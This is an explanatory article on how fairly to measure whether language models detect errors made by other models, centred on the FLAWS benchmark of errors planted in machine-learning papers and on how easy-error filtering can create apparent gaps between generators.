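# How hard errors made by language models are for other models to detect, and how to measure it fairly

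## What does it mean for an error to be hard for a model to detect?

Language models now check a good deal of what other language models write, such as proofs, programs and scientific texts, to find mistakes before anyone relies on it. Conference organisers also use automated checks. According to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR ran a reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed invented citations. The usefulness of such checks depends on the mistakes they catch, and several studies have found that models catch the mistakes of some models less often than those of others.

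The generator is the model, person or program that makes the errors. The detector is the model that looks for them. Many papers call the generator a solver and the detector a verifier, critic or judge.

### One flawed solution

Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. What is the probability that the two numbers have an even sum? GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned that two numbers have an even sum if both are even or both are odd, that only one prime is even, and that both numbers must therefore be odd. This gave 5 × 5 = 25 of the 36 possible pairs, and an answer of 25/36. GPT-4o left out one pair, in which Paul and Jesse both choose 2. Counting that pair gives 26/36, or 13/18.

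Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave this solution to Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked whether it was correct. The detector accepted it and repeated the faulty step in its own explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, had also got the problem wrong. It listed the cases correctly, but then added up all of them, including the one it had just labelled odd, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that solution and worked out 13/18 in the process, so the problem was within its ability. The two cases had the same problem, detector and instructions, but different generators. This is one hand-picked pair, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

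A different detector might have caught GPT-4o's mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against a list of requirements. The items they misjudged overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, so one strong detector often correctly judges an item that another gets wrong. Some errors do seem to be hard for most detectors, though. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

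How hard an error is to detect also depends on the task. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to solve, but checking an answer about an obscure fact requires much the same knowledge as giving one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that checking improved results more on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual recall. Within a single task, the kind of error also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people explanations of moral judgements, most of which contained a deliberate flaw. Participants flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. Park and colleagues also tested models, which were similarly weak at detecting omissions. In the primes problem, Llama's error was a contradiction and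 GPT-4o's was an omission.

Whether a model detects an error also depends on its instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 conference manuscripts and had two models review them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% of the same errors when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims.

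How hard an error is to detect depends on the generator, the detector, the material and the instructions, so the chance of detection can be written as p(g, d, m, i). Saying that one generator's errors are harder to detect than another's means that p is lower for that generator when d, m and i are held fixed. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from studies in which something else changed along with g.

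### Planted and unprompted errors

A planted error is one that somebody puts into sound material on purpose. An unprompted error is one that a model makes while trying to do the task correctly, as GPT-4o did with the primes.

Researchers plant errors mainly so that they know which errors a detector should find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper, so nobody can say what share of them a detector found. But a list of planted errors can also be wrong. In a manual audit of 40 planted errors from that benchmark, 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors, so a detector that correctly passed over those 2 would lose marks for missing them.

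The larger worry is that planted errors differ from the ones that models and people make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors at three levels of severity and notes that its mix of errors may not match the natural one. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. A language model wrote the contradictions, and their unnatural wording may have made them easier to find. But the real mistakes may also have been of different kinds, which could explain the gap instead.

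Unprompted errors avoid this problem, but someone has to establish where they are. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked solutions by twelve open models. The team added up to two more experts when the first three disagreed, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among the solutions kept from the hardest problem set, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the error-free ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions probably included many with debatable or subtle errors, which a study of hard-to-detect errors should cover.

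### Three detection tasks

Studies ask detectors to do different things, and the results are not interchangeable.

A detector that **judges a whole answer** says only whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues use this task, as do Lu and colleagues. It is easy to score, because a program can compare the final answer with a key, but a correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. A detector may reasonably reject such a solution, but scoring against the key counts the rejection as a mistake.

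**Locating the faulty passage.** In ProcessBench, a model must give the number of the earliest wrong step in a solution, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is sound. In one example, the problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads to 28 instead of 152. The checking model should answer 2, meaning the third step. The benchmark uses the earliest error because later steps may follow validly from a false premise, which makes it unclear whether to call them wrong. Locating an error correctly does not prove that the model understands it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that identified the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but gave 22 as the corrected answer, when the true answer was 12.

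In a ranking task, the detector returns up to k passages, most suspicious first, and succeeds if any of them contains the error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses this task for errors planted in scientific papers, with k up to 10. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of errors found by the best detector from 9% to 39%.

### Catch rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

Suppose a detector gives verdicts on 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones (the numbers are invented):

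| | Detector flags an error | Detector accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 60 (caught) | 40 (missed) |
| 100 right answers | 15 (false alarms) | 85 (rightly accepted) |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the detector finds, here 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the detector wrongly flags, here 15%.

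A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every error. In the citation tests by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the faulty references and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91.6%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 70.2% of the valid references, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 16.1%.

Unlike these rates, the share of flags that are justified depends on how common errors are. In the table, 60 of the 75 flags are justified, or 80%. If the same detector checked 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones, it would on average raise 12 justified flags and 27 false alarms, so only 31% of its flags would be justified.

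### Conflicting names for the same rates

The literature has no agreed vocabulary here, and the trouble starts with the word "positive". Authors who see the detector as a filter for good answers call acceptance positive. Authors who see it as an alarm call a flag positive. The label "false positive rate" therefore has two opposite meanings, and a reader who misses this can take a gullible detector for a suspicious one. Here are the labels from three works, with the values that the invented detector would get:

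| Work | Label | What it counts | Plain term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | true negative rate | wrong answers that the detector rejects | catch rate | 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | true positive rate | right answers that the detector accepts | one minus the false alarm rate | 85% |
| Lu and colleagues | false positive rate | wrong answers that the detector accepts | miss rate | 40% |
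| Lu and colleagues | false negative rate | right answers that the detector rejects | false alarm rate | 15% |
| Kim and colleagues | detection rate | faulty references that the detector flags | catch rate | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues | false positive rate | valid references that the detector flags | false alarm rate | 15% |

*SLMJury* (2026) follows Lu and colleagues in using "false positive" for a wrong solution that a judge accepted. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) mixes the two conventions, using "true positive" for a sound explanation that the detector accepts and "false positive" for a sound one that it rejects. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "false-alarm rate" for how often a model reports an error in reasoning that human annotators verified as correct.

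"F1" also needs care because it can refer to two different measures. It usually means the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are justified, which is 69% in the invented example. In ProcessBench it means the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, which would be 70% with the same counts. The two measures differ more when errors are rare. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the ProcessBench version.

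### Odds and log-odds

Many studies report differences in detection as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. In Alharbi's experiment, the extra instruction raised the catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The odds rose from 0.121/0.879 = 0.138 to 0.222/0.778 = 0.285, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.07. Alharbi reports 2.05, from a regression on the individual reviews.

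The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 2.05 (an odds ratio of 2.05) adds 0.72 to the log-odds. Analysts like this scale because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which leaves them little room to change near those limits. Adding 0.72 raises a catch rate of 50% to 67%, but raises one of 90% only to 95%. Two generators can therefore differ by 17 percentage points for one detector and by 5 for another, even though the odds ratio is the same.

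Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an error was detected, works on the log-odds scale. In its simplest form, it assigns a number to each generator and each detector, and adds the two to predict the log-odds of detection. This assumes that switching generators shifts the log-odds equally for every detector, which is false if a model is unusually bad at detecting its own errors.

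### Two readings of a gap

If the same detectors, with the same material and instructions, find fewer of generator B's errors than of generator A's, B may make subtler errors. The gap can also arise because the people who built the test removed more of B's easy errors than of A's. Many benchmarks include an easy-error filter, a step that discards errors that a model judges too easy or detects.

Two generators, A and B, can make exactly the same errors and still have different catch rates if a filter removes more of B's easy errors than A's. Suppose each produces 50 easy errors, which a detector catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it catches 20% of the time. The catch rate is 50% for both. If a filter then removes 40 of B's easy errors and none of A's, the detector will catch on average 8 of B's 10 remaining easy errors and 10 of its 50 hard ones. B's catch rate falls to 30%,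 while A's stays at 50%.

Xi and colleagues found that their planted errors from GPT-5 were harder to detect than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a difference in log-odds of −0.49 at k = 10 (an odds ratio of 0.61). They say that the two models' errors may really differ, or that the models may have filtered out different numbers of easy errors, and they don't decide between these explanations.

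## What did the study of errors planted in scientific papers find?

All five models tested in FLAWS, including GPT-5 itself, found a smaller share of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xi and colleagues had these two models, from OpenAI and Google, plant the errors in machine-learning papers. The benchmark consists of 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error, 448 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 from GPT-5. Both sets draw on the same 623 papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so at least 90 papers appear in both.

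### How the errors got into the papers

Xi and colleagues chose accepted papers because a weak paper may already contain serious mistakes, and a detector that reported those instead of the planted error would unfairly lose credit. They took only papers first posted after January 2025, so the detectors were less likely to have seen the originals in training. They also needed each paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to typeset it, because models edit LaTeX more reliably than a PDF.

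Each generator first read a paper's source and listed its major claims. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Its instructions were to insert subtle conceptual errors that the paper's authors might have made and that a master's student wouldn't easily spot without reading the paper in depth. Typos, misused citations and sentences that flatly contradict the ones around them were not allowed. A reader also had to be able to identify each error from the text alone.

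One of the papers is about collusion in peer review, where reviewers bid for each other's papers in the hope of reviewing them. It reports that colluders could be assigned up to 30% of their group's papers without detection. In its experiments, a score for each reviewer and paper determines who reviews what. The score is half the similarity between the reviewer's own writing and the paper, and a bid doubles it. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error by changing the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. For a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but with the new formula it raises the score only to 0.36. That is often too little to override a better match elsewhere, so the reported 30% no longer follows from the method. The new formula looks ordinary, and a reader has to think through how the assignment works to notice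 the error.

A program put each altered passage into the source. The generator then listed any other passages that the change had made wrong. For the collusion paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed five, all reporting the colluders' success. The answer key consisted of the altered passages and these additional ones.

The generator also screened its own errors, first rejecting altered passages that openly stated the mistake or only pointed out an existing weakness of the paper. An easy-error filter then removed errors that the generator rated too easy or that a fresh copy of the generator found. Xi and colleagues compiled the remaining papers into PDFs, dropped those that failed to compile, and kept one randomly chosen error per paper.

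### What counted as finding an error

The five detectors were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, Grok 4 from xAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each received the PDF and an instruction to quote up to ten passages with the most serious technical errors, starting with the worst. The instruction didn't mention that anyone had planted an error. No quotation could be longer than the longest passage in the answer key, since a detector could otherwise succeed by quoting the whole paper.

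A program then compared each quotation with each passage in the key, using a word-level edit similarity:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) / (number of words in the longer passage)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. If a 40-word passage in the key and a 36-word quotation are 10 edits apart, their similarity is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. A detector may quote only part of a passage or more than all of it, so the program also compares each run of consecutive sentences in one text with the whole of the other and keeps the highest similarity. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match.

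In the second method, a copy of the generator judged whether any of the quotations came from the same place in the paper as the key. A detector got credit for finding the error if either method produced a match.

On the collusion paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find its own error: none of the four passages it quoted matched. Grok 4 quoted seven passages, and the sixth contained the altered formula, with a similarity of 0.62. The model judge wrongly rejected this quotation, so Grok 4 got credit only from the word comparison. It would have got no credit if only the first five quotations had counted.

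Both methods check only the location of the error. Quoting the right passage for the wrong reason still counts as a catch, so the catch rates may overstate how often the detectors correctly identified what was wrong.

Xi and colleagues compared the automatic scoring with human judgement on 29 papers that appear in both sets. Three graduate-level machine-learning researchers served as annotators, with two judging each paper. The two annotators agreed on 253 of 285 verdicts about whether a detector had found the error, and the automatic scoring matched 246 of those. In six of the seven mismatches, it counted an error as found when the humans judged it missed, so it slightly overstates how often detectors find errors.

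### Catch rates on the two sets

These are the catch rates when all ten quotations count (k = 10). The odds ratios follow from the two percentages in each row.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors (448) | GPT-5's errors (265) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% (own errors) | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 0.61 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 0.55 |
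| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% (own errors) | 13.6% | 0.52 |

The five detectors rank in the same order on both sets, and each scores 7 to 13 percentage points lower on GPT-5's errors. All five returned about as many quotations for one set as for the other (GPT-5 averaged 8.6 for the Gemini set and 8.4 for its own), so the lower scores aren't explained by fewer guesses.

The number of guesses helps explain the differences between detectors. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine quotations, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned about five and Gemini 2.5 Pro about four. Over the whole benchmark, Grok 4 was almost level with GPT-5 when only the first quotation counted, but when up to ten counted, it reached 23.4% against GPT-5's 39.1%.

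All the catch rates are low, and one reason may be that published papers already contain many real mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that counted an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in things like formulas, calculations and tables. Some of these may be false alarms. But if the true number is close to that, a detector on FLAWS could use several of its ten quotations on real mistakes and get no credit for them. Many of those mistakes are probably too minor for a list of the most serious errors, so it's hard to say how much this matters. FLAWS also has no unaltered copies of the papers, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* points out, so it provides no false alarm rate. Without one, we can't tell whether a detector that quotes nine passages per paper is thorough or just flags too much.

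### The size of the gap in log-odds

Xi and colleagues measured the gap with an additive logistic regression:

log-odds of detection = −3 + β (detector) + γ (generator)

A higher β means a better detector, and a lower γ means errors that are harder to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro's γ is 0 by definition, so GPT-5's γ is the gap between the two. The −3 is an arbitrary constant that keeps the detectors' numbers positive. (One passage of the paper swaps the two letters; the meanings here are those in its table of results.)

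At k = 10, GPT-5's γ is −0.49 (standard error 0.11) and DeepSeek's β is 2.56. DeepSeek's predicted log-odds of detection on Gemini's errors are −3 + 2.56 = −0.44, a probability of 39.2%. On GPT-5's errors, they are −0.44 − 0.49 = −0.93, or 28.3%. The observed rates were 39.3% and 28.3%. The fit is a little looser for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose predicted rates are 24.4% on Gemini's errors and 16.5% on GPT-5's, compared with observed rates of 25.0% and 15.5%.

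The odds ratio of 0.61 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.76, based on the standard error. The gap doesn't depend much on how many quotations count, since γ is −0.48 at k = 1, −0.55 at k = 3 and −0.41 at k = 6.

The regression leaves out the two pairs in which GPT-5 looked for GPT-5's errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for Gemini's. Xi and colleagues wanted to avoid bias from using the same model twice, which an additive regression has no term for. Another reason to exclude these pairs is the way FLAWS was built. A copy of each generator had already searched for that generator's errors, and the filter had removed the ones it found. GPT-5's own set therefore contained only errors that GPT-5 had already missed once.

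After this exclusion, GPT-5 appears only with Gemini's errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only with GPT-5's. Neither provides a comparison between the two sets, so the estimate of γ comes entirely from the other three detectors. Their separate log odds ratios are −0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), −0.50 (DeepSeek) and −0.39 (Grok 4). These are close enough, given the sample sizes, to be consistent with a single shift for all three.

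The fitted model can also predict catch rates for the excluded pairs, assuming that detecting one's own errors is no different from detecting another model's. It predicts that GPT-5 would catch 32.5% of its own errors, and GPT-5 caught 30.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it predicts 20.4%, and the observed rate was 23.4%. Both differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's poor result on its own errors is therefore about what we would expect, given how hard those errors were for the other detectors.

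The standard error of 0.11 is probably too small. Calculating it from the catch rates gives the same figure if every verdict is treated as independent, but the detectors all checked the same errors, and an error that one detector misses is more likely to be missed by the others. If the three detectors' results were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 0.19. Even then, the gap would be more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

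### Other differences between the two sets

The regression measures the gap but can't identify its cause, because γ combines the effects of every difference between the two sets. The easy-error filter is one of several such differences.

Both generators started from the same 623 papers, but a paper dropped out of a set if none of its errors passed the filter or if it failed to compile. The two sets may therefore contain different papers. Those in the GPT-5 set might be longer or more difficult, which would make any error in them harder to find.

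**Each generator helped to grade the detection of its own errors.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer keys for its errors and served as the model judge for them, and GPT-5 did the same for its own. A more lenient judge would raise the catch rates on its set. So would an answer key with more passages, because a detector could get credit for quoting any of them. In the collusion paper, a detector could have got credit by quoting any of the five passages about the colluders' success, without noticing the formula. Longer passages would also raise the catch rates, because the longest one in the key set the limit on how much a detector could quote. If Gemini tended to list more or longer passages than GPT-5 did, its errors would look easier to detect even if they weren't.

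The human annotations address much of both problems, because they cover the same 29 papers in each set and people rather than a model gave the verdicts. Both annotators agreed that the detectors had found the error in 41 of 145 cases (28%) for Gemini's errors and 22 of 140 (16%) for GPT-5's. They disagreed on 18 and 14 cases, respectively. Counting every disputed case as a miss for Gemini's errors and as a catch for GPT-5's would narrow the gap to 28% against 26%, but would not close it.

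This is the best evidence in the study that the gap isn't just an artefact of the scoring or the choice of papers, but the sample is small. The 285 verdicts cover only 57 errors and include the own-model pairs. The length limit from the answer keys had also shaped the quotations that the annotators saw.

If more of GPT-5's errors than Gemini's were invalid, the catch rates on the GPT-5 set would be unfairly low. The annotators accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's 29, rejecting one because it required information from outside the paper. In a pilot on 20 other papers, both generators produced valid errors for 19. A difference this small hardly affects the catch rates. If 1 in 29 of GPT-5's errors were impossible to find, DeepSeek would have caught 29.3% of the rest, compared with 28.3% of the whole set. Because the sample was only 29 errors, the true share of invalid errors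 in the GPT-5 set could be as high as about 18%. Even then, DeepSeek would have caught only about 34% of the valid ones, compared with 39% in the Gemini set.

Before any screening, GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors for the 623 papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025. Each error undermines one claim, so GPT-5 must have listed more than twice as many claims per paper (about 15, against 6 or 7), probably including more minor ones. A detector that finds an error undermining a minor claim may still leave it out of a list of the ten most serious problems.

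**Different kinds of error.** Each generator sorted its own errors into categories, with these results for the errors in the final benchmark:

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro's set | GPT-5's set |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 57% | 39% |
| Algorithm or proof | 24% | 28% |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 12% | 16% |
| Implementation | 6% | 6% |
| Reported results | 0% | 7% |
| Inconsistent definitions, or no category | 1% | 3% |

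Some of this difference existed before the easy-error filter, when 48% of Gemini's errors and 34% of GPT-5's concerned assumptions. The generators also favoured different parts of the paper, with errors confined to the experiments and results making up 28% of the GPT-5 set and 18% of the Gemini set. Models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong, and two models may classify the same error differently, for example as an assumption or an analysis.

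Xi and colleagues ranked the detectors separately for each of the three most common kinds of error, and GPT-5 came first each time. Those rankings don't show whether the gap between the generators holds within each kind. GPT-5 may plant subtler errors of every kind, or it may plant more of the kinds that are hard to find.

Differences in claims and kinds of error can make one model's errors harder to detect than another's, while differences in papers and scoring make the comparison unfair. If GPT-5 tends to choose targets that detectors overlook, its errors really are harder to detect, at least when someone asks it to plant them. Shorter answer keys might affect how detections are scored, but they don't make the errors themselves harder to detect.

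### Newer models

All the models in FLAWS date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. There appear to be no FLAWS results for these newer models. Xi and colleagues extended the benchmark, with the same 2025 models, to 100 papers from conferences on computer security, software engineering, programming languages and computer architecture. The extension contains 67 errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48 by GPT-5. At k = 10, GPT-5 found 46.3%, DeepSeek 27.8%, Grok 4 27.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.6%.

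GPT-5's lead in this extension is less impressive than it looks, because Xi and colleagues evidently again didn't test either model on its own errors. GPT-5's 46.3% corresponds to 31 of the 67 Gemini errors, and no whole number out of all 115 gives that percentage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.6% likewise corresponds to 7 of GPT-5's 48 errors. If GPT-5's errors are harder to detect outside machine learning too, Gemini had the harder test. The other three detectors were tested on both sets, but their results are pooled, so the extension doesn't show whether GPT-5's errors are in fact harder there.

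Other benchmarks suggest that newer detectors would do better on FLAWS. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of 180 errors planted in 15 machine-learning papers, with a prompt of nearly a thousand lines. But those errors ranged from typos to blatant contradictions, and no filter had removed the easy ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones, so the lower score could be due to the field, the model that planted the errors, or both.

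Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that models are weak at detecting omissions in explanations of moral judgements. It also shows that the choice of planted errors can affect the catch rate, since errors from a generator that mostly deletes information would look harder to catch than errors from one that mostly inserts wrong numbers.

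For *SciReview*, human experts planted the errors, and the difficulty levels came from testing them on several frontier models. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm meant failing the whole attempt. FLAWS has no such penalty for false alarms.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) removed the need to search a long paper for the error. They showed models two versions of a proposed experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The versions typically differed in about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Its mistakes suggest that some planted flaws are hard to recognise even when the detector has only a small difference to examine.

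None of these tests has two models plant errors in the same papers, so they give little evidence about whether the gap in FLAWS would persist with stronger detectors. Even if the odds ratio stayed the same, the gap would be harder to see, because a detector that caught 95% of Gemini's errors would catch 92% of GPT-5's.

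## Could filtering out easy errors have produced the gap?

Xi and colleagues leave open whether GPT-5's errors really are harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, whether Gemini filtered out fewer of its easy ones, or both. The filtering explanation is easier to examine because they published the number of errors that remained after each step.

### How many errors each step removed

Every valid error had to pass three more steps. First, a fresh copy of the generator judged whether a language model reviewing the PDF would find the error less than about 20% of the time. It saw the original passage, the altered passage, an explanation of the mistake and the whole paper. Next, a program searched the paper's source for the original passage, to replace it with the altered one, and dropped the error if it found no close match. Finally, another copy of the generator searched the altered source. Xi and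 colleagues told it that someone had broken one of the paper's claims and asked it for up to ten suspicious passages. They discarded every error it found.

These are the numbers left after each step, with the share of the row above:

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors | GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Valid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Rated hard enough to find | 3,373 (84%) | 1,722 (19%) |
| Passage located in the source | 2,971 (88%) | 1,358 (79%) |
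| Missed in the search | 1,560 (53%) | 632 (47%) |

The searches removed about half of each set, but the ratings removed very different shares. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected only 16%. The pattern was similar on the 100 papers from other areas of computer science, where Gemini kept 604 of 741 errors and GPT-5 kept 299 of 1,726. So the big difference in filtering comes from how easy each model rated its own errors, and Xi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate those ratings are.

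The search probably didn't create the gap. In the final test, GPT-5's odds of catching an error were between 2.5 and 3 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's on both sets. If that advantage also held in the search, and the two pools of errors were equally hard, GPT-5 should have found about 70% of its own errors, given that Gemini found 47% of its own, but it found 53%. This calculation is rough because the searching models read the source instead of the PDF and knew that there was an error. Still, it suggests that GPT-5's errors were already harder when the search began, either because GPT-5 wrote harder errors or because its ratings had filtered out the easy ones.

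The rejection rates alone don't show whether filtering produced the gap. GPT-5 wrote more than twice as many errors per paper, and many of the extra ones may have been crude. In that case, if both models applied the same standard accurately, GPT-5 would reject more errors, but the two final sets would still be equally hard. Filtering produces a gap only if the errors one model lets through are harder than those the other lets through.

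### How a filter can separate identical generators

Suppose that two generators write exactly the same mixture of errors. Half are easy, and a detector catches each of them with probability 0.6. Half are hard, and a detector catches each of them with probability 0.1. A filter searches for the errors, discards those it finds, and may then search the remainder again. Starting from 1,000 errors, the expected results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

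| Searches before the test | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Catch rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| One | 200 | 450 | 25% |
| Three | 32 | 365 | 14% |

After one search, the test would catch 0.6 × 200 + 0.1 × 450 = 165 of the 650 remaining errors, or 25%. If two generators are identical, but one's errors go through one search and the other's go through three, the second generator's errors will look much harder to detect. The gap would be −0.73 in log-odds, compared with −0.49 in FLAWS.

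A single search leaves many easy errors behind because a detector can miss an easy error by chance. Xi and colleagues recognised this but expected that repeating the search would remove only a few more errors. Their results suggest it would remove more than that. In the final test, GPT-5 caught 31% of the errors that another copy of GPT-5 had missed in the search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23%. Both models worked from the PDF, with no hint that there was an error to find. However, the test's criteria for a match were slightly more lenient than the search's.

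The example also assumes that the same errors are easy for the filter and the test detectors to catch. If an error's difficulty for the filter is unrelated to its difficulty for the test detectors, the catch rate stays at 35% however often the filter searches. If the errors that are hard for the filter are exactly the ones that are easy for the test detectors, one search raises the catch rate to 45%.

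The errors that different systems miss seem to overlap partly. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the other systems together found 22 of the 29 planted errors that the best system had missed.

Filtered exam questions show the same partial overlap. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model can answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, attempted each question eight times, seeing only the options in shuffled order. Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. On a sample of the removed questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone, where guessing would give 25%. The questions that were easy for Haiku were therefore mostly easy for the other models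 too.

But GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than Haiku, still scored 52% on the questions that survived, while Haiku scored 20%. Ovcharov also found that the filter tended to lower a model's score more the more often its answers agreed with Haiku's. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but 0.58 without an outlier that answered "A" to almost everything. Guessing from the options is a different task from finding errors in a paper, but a weak filter can evidently leave in many items that a stronger model finds easy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which filtered its own errors in FLAWS, had the lowest catch rate of the five detectors on both sets.

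### How accurate are the ratings?

Rejecting more errors makes the remaining ones harder only to the extent that the ratings track real difficulty. If GPT-5 had rejected 81% of its errors at random, the remaining 19% would be as hard as the original pool.

Neither model kept closely to the 20% standard. GPT-5 found 53% of the errors it had just rated hard enough, and Gemini found 47%, although the hint made the search easier than an ordinary review. The final test more closely matches the situation the prompt described. In that test, the five detectors caught on average 32% of Gemini's errors and 22% of GPT-5's, even though the searches had already removed about half of each set. GPT-5 seems to have come closer to the standard, and Gemini seems to have been too ready to call an error hard. This favours the filtering explanation but isn't decisive, because the same averages would result if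 the models were equally lenient and GPT-5 wrote subtler errors.

Xi and colleagues also looked at some errors before and after filtering, and reported four main reasons for removing errors. Some were mathematically trivial, some directly contradicted another part of the paper, some changed the method into an obviously infeasible one, and some went against well-known principles of the field. These sound like easy errors, but Xi and colleagues gave no counts and didn't say how many subtle errors were also removed.

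Such losses can be large. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search, researchers checked 120 items that a model had discarded in each of two filtering steps. They would have kept 51 from one step and 59 from the other. That filter was meant to remove flawed questions, not easy ones, and its designers preferred losing good questions to keeping bad ones. The FLAWS ratings may be better or worse, but nobody has checked a sample of the discarded errors in this way.

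**Evidence from exam questions.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the nearest measurement of models' opinions about difficulty in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They gave 21 models questions from medical, English and university admission exams, with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question would be for students. Separately, the models answered the questions themselves. Li and colleagues then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a model had rated a question it got wrong as more difficult than one it got right. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest value, 0.67. The study included no Gemini models.

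Even ratings as weak as these could matter when a filter is very strict. Suppose that GPT-5 and Gemini write equally hard errors, of which the detectors would catch 35%. Suppose also that the two models' ratings are equally accurate, and that ratings of caught errors and of missed errors follow normal curves with the same spread. GPT-5 keeps the 19% of errors that it rates hardest, and Gemini keeps 84%. The catch rates would then be:

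| AUROC of the ratings | Gemini's errors | GPT-5's errors | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 0.56 | 34% | 28% | −0.25 |
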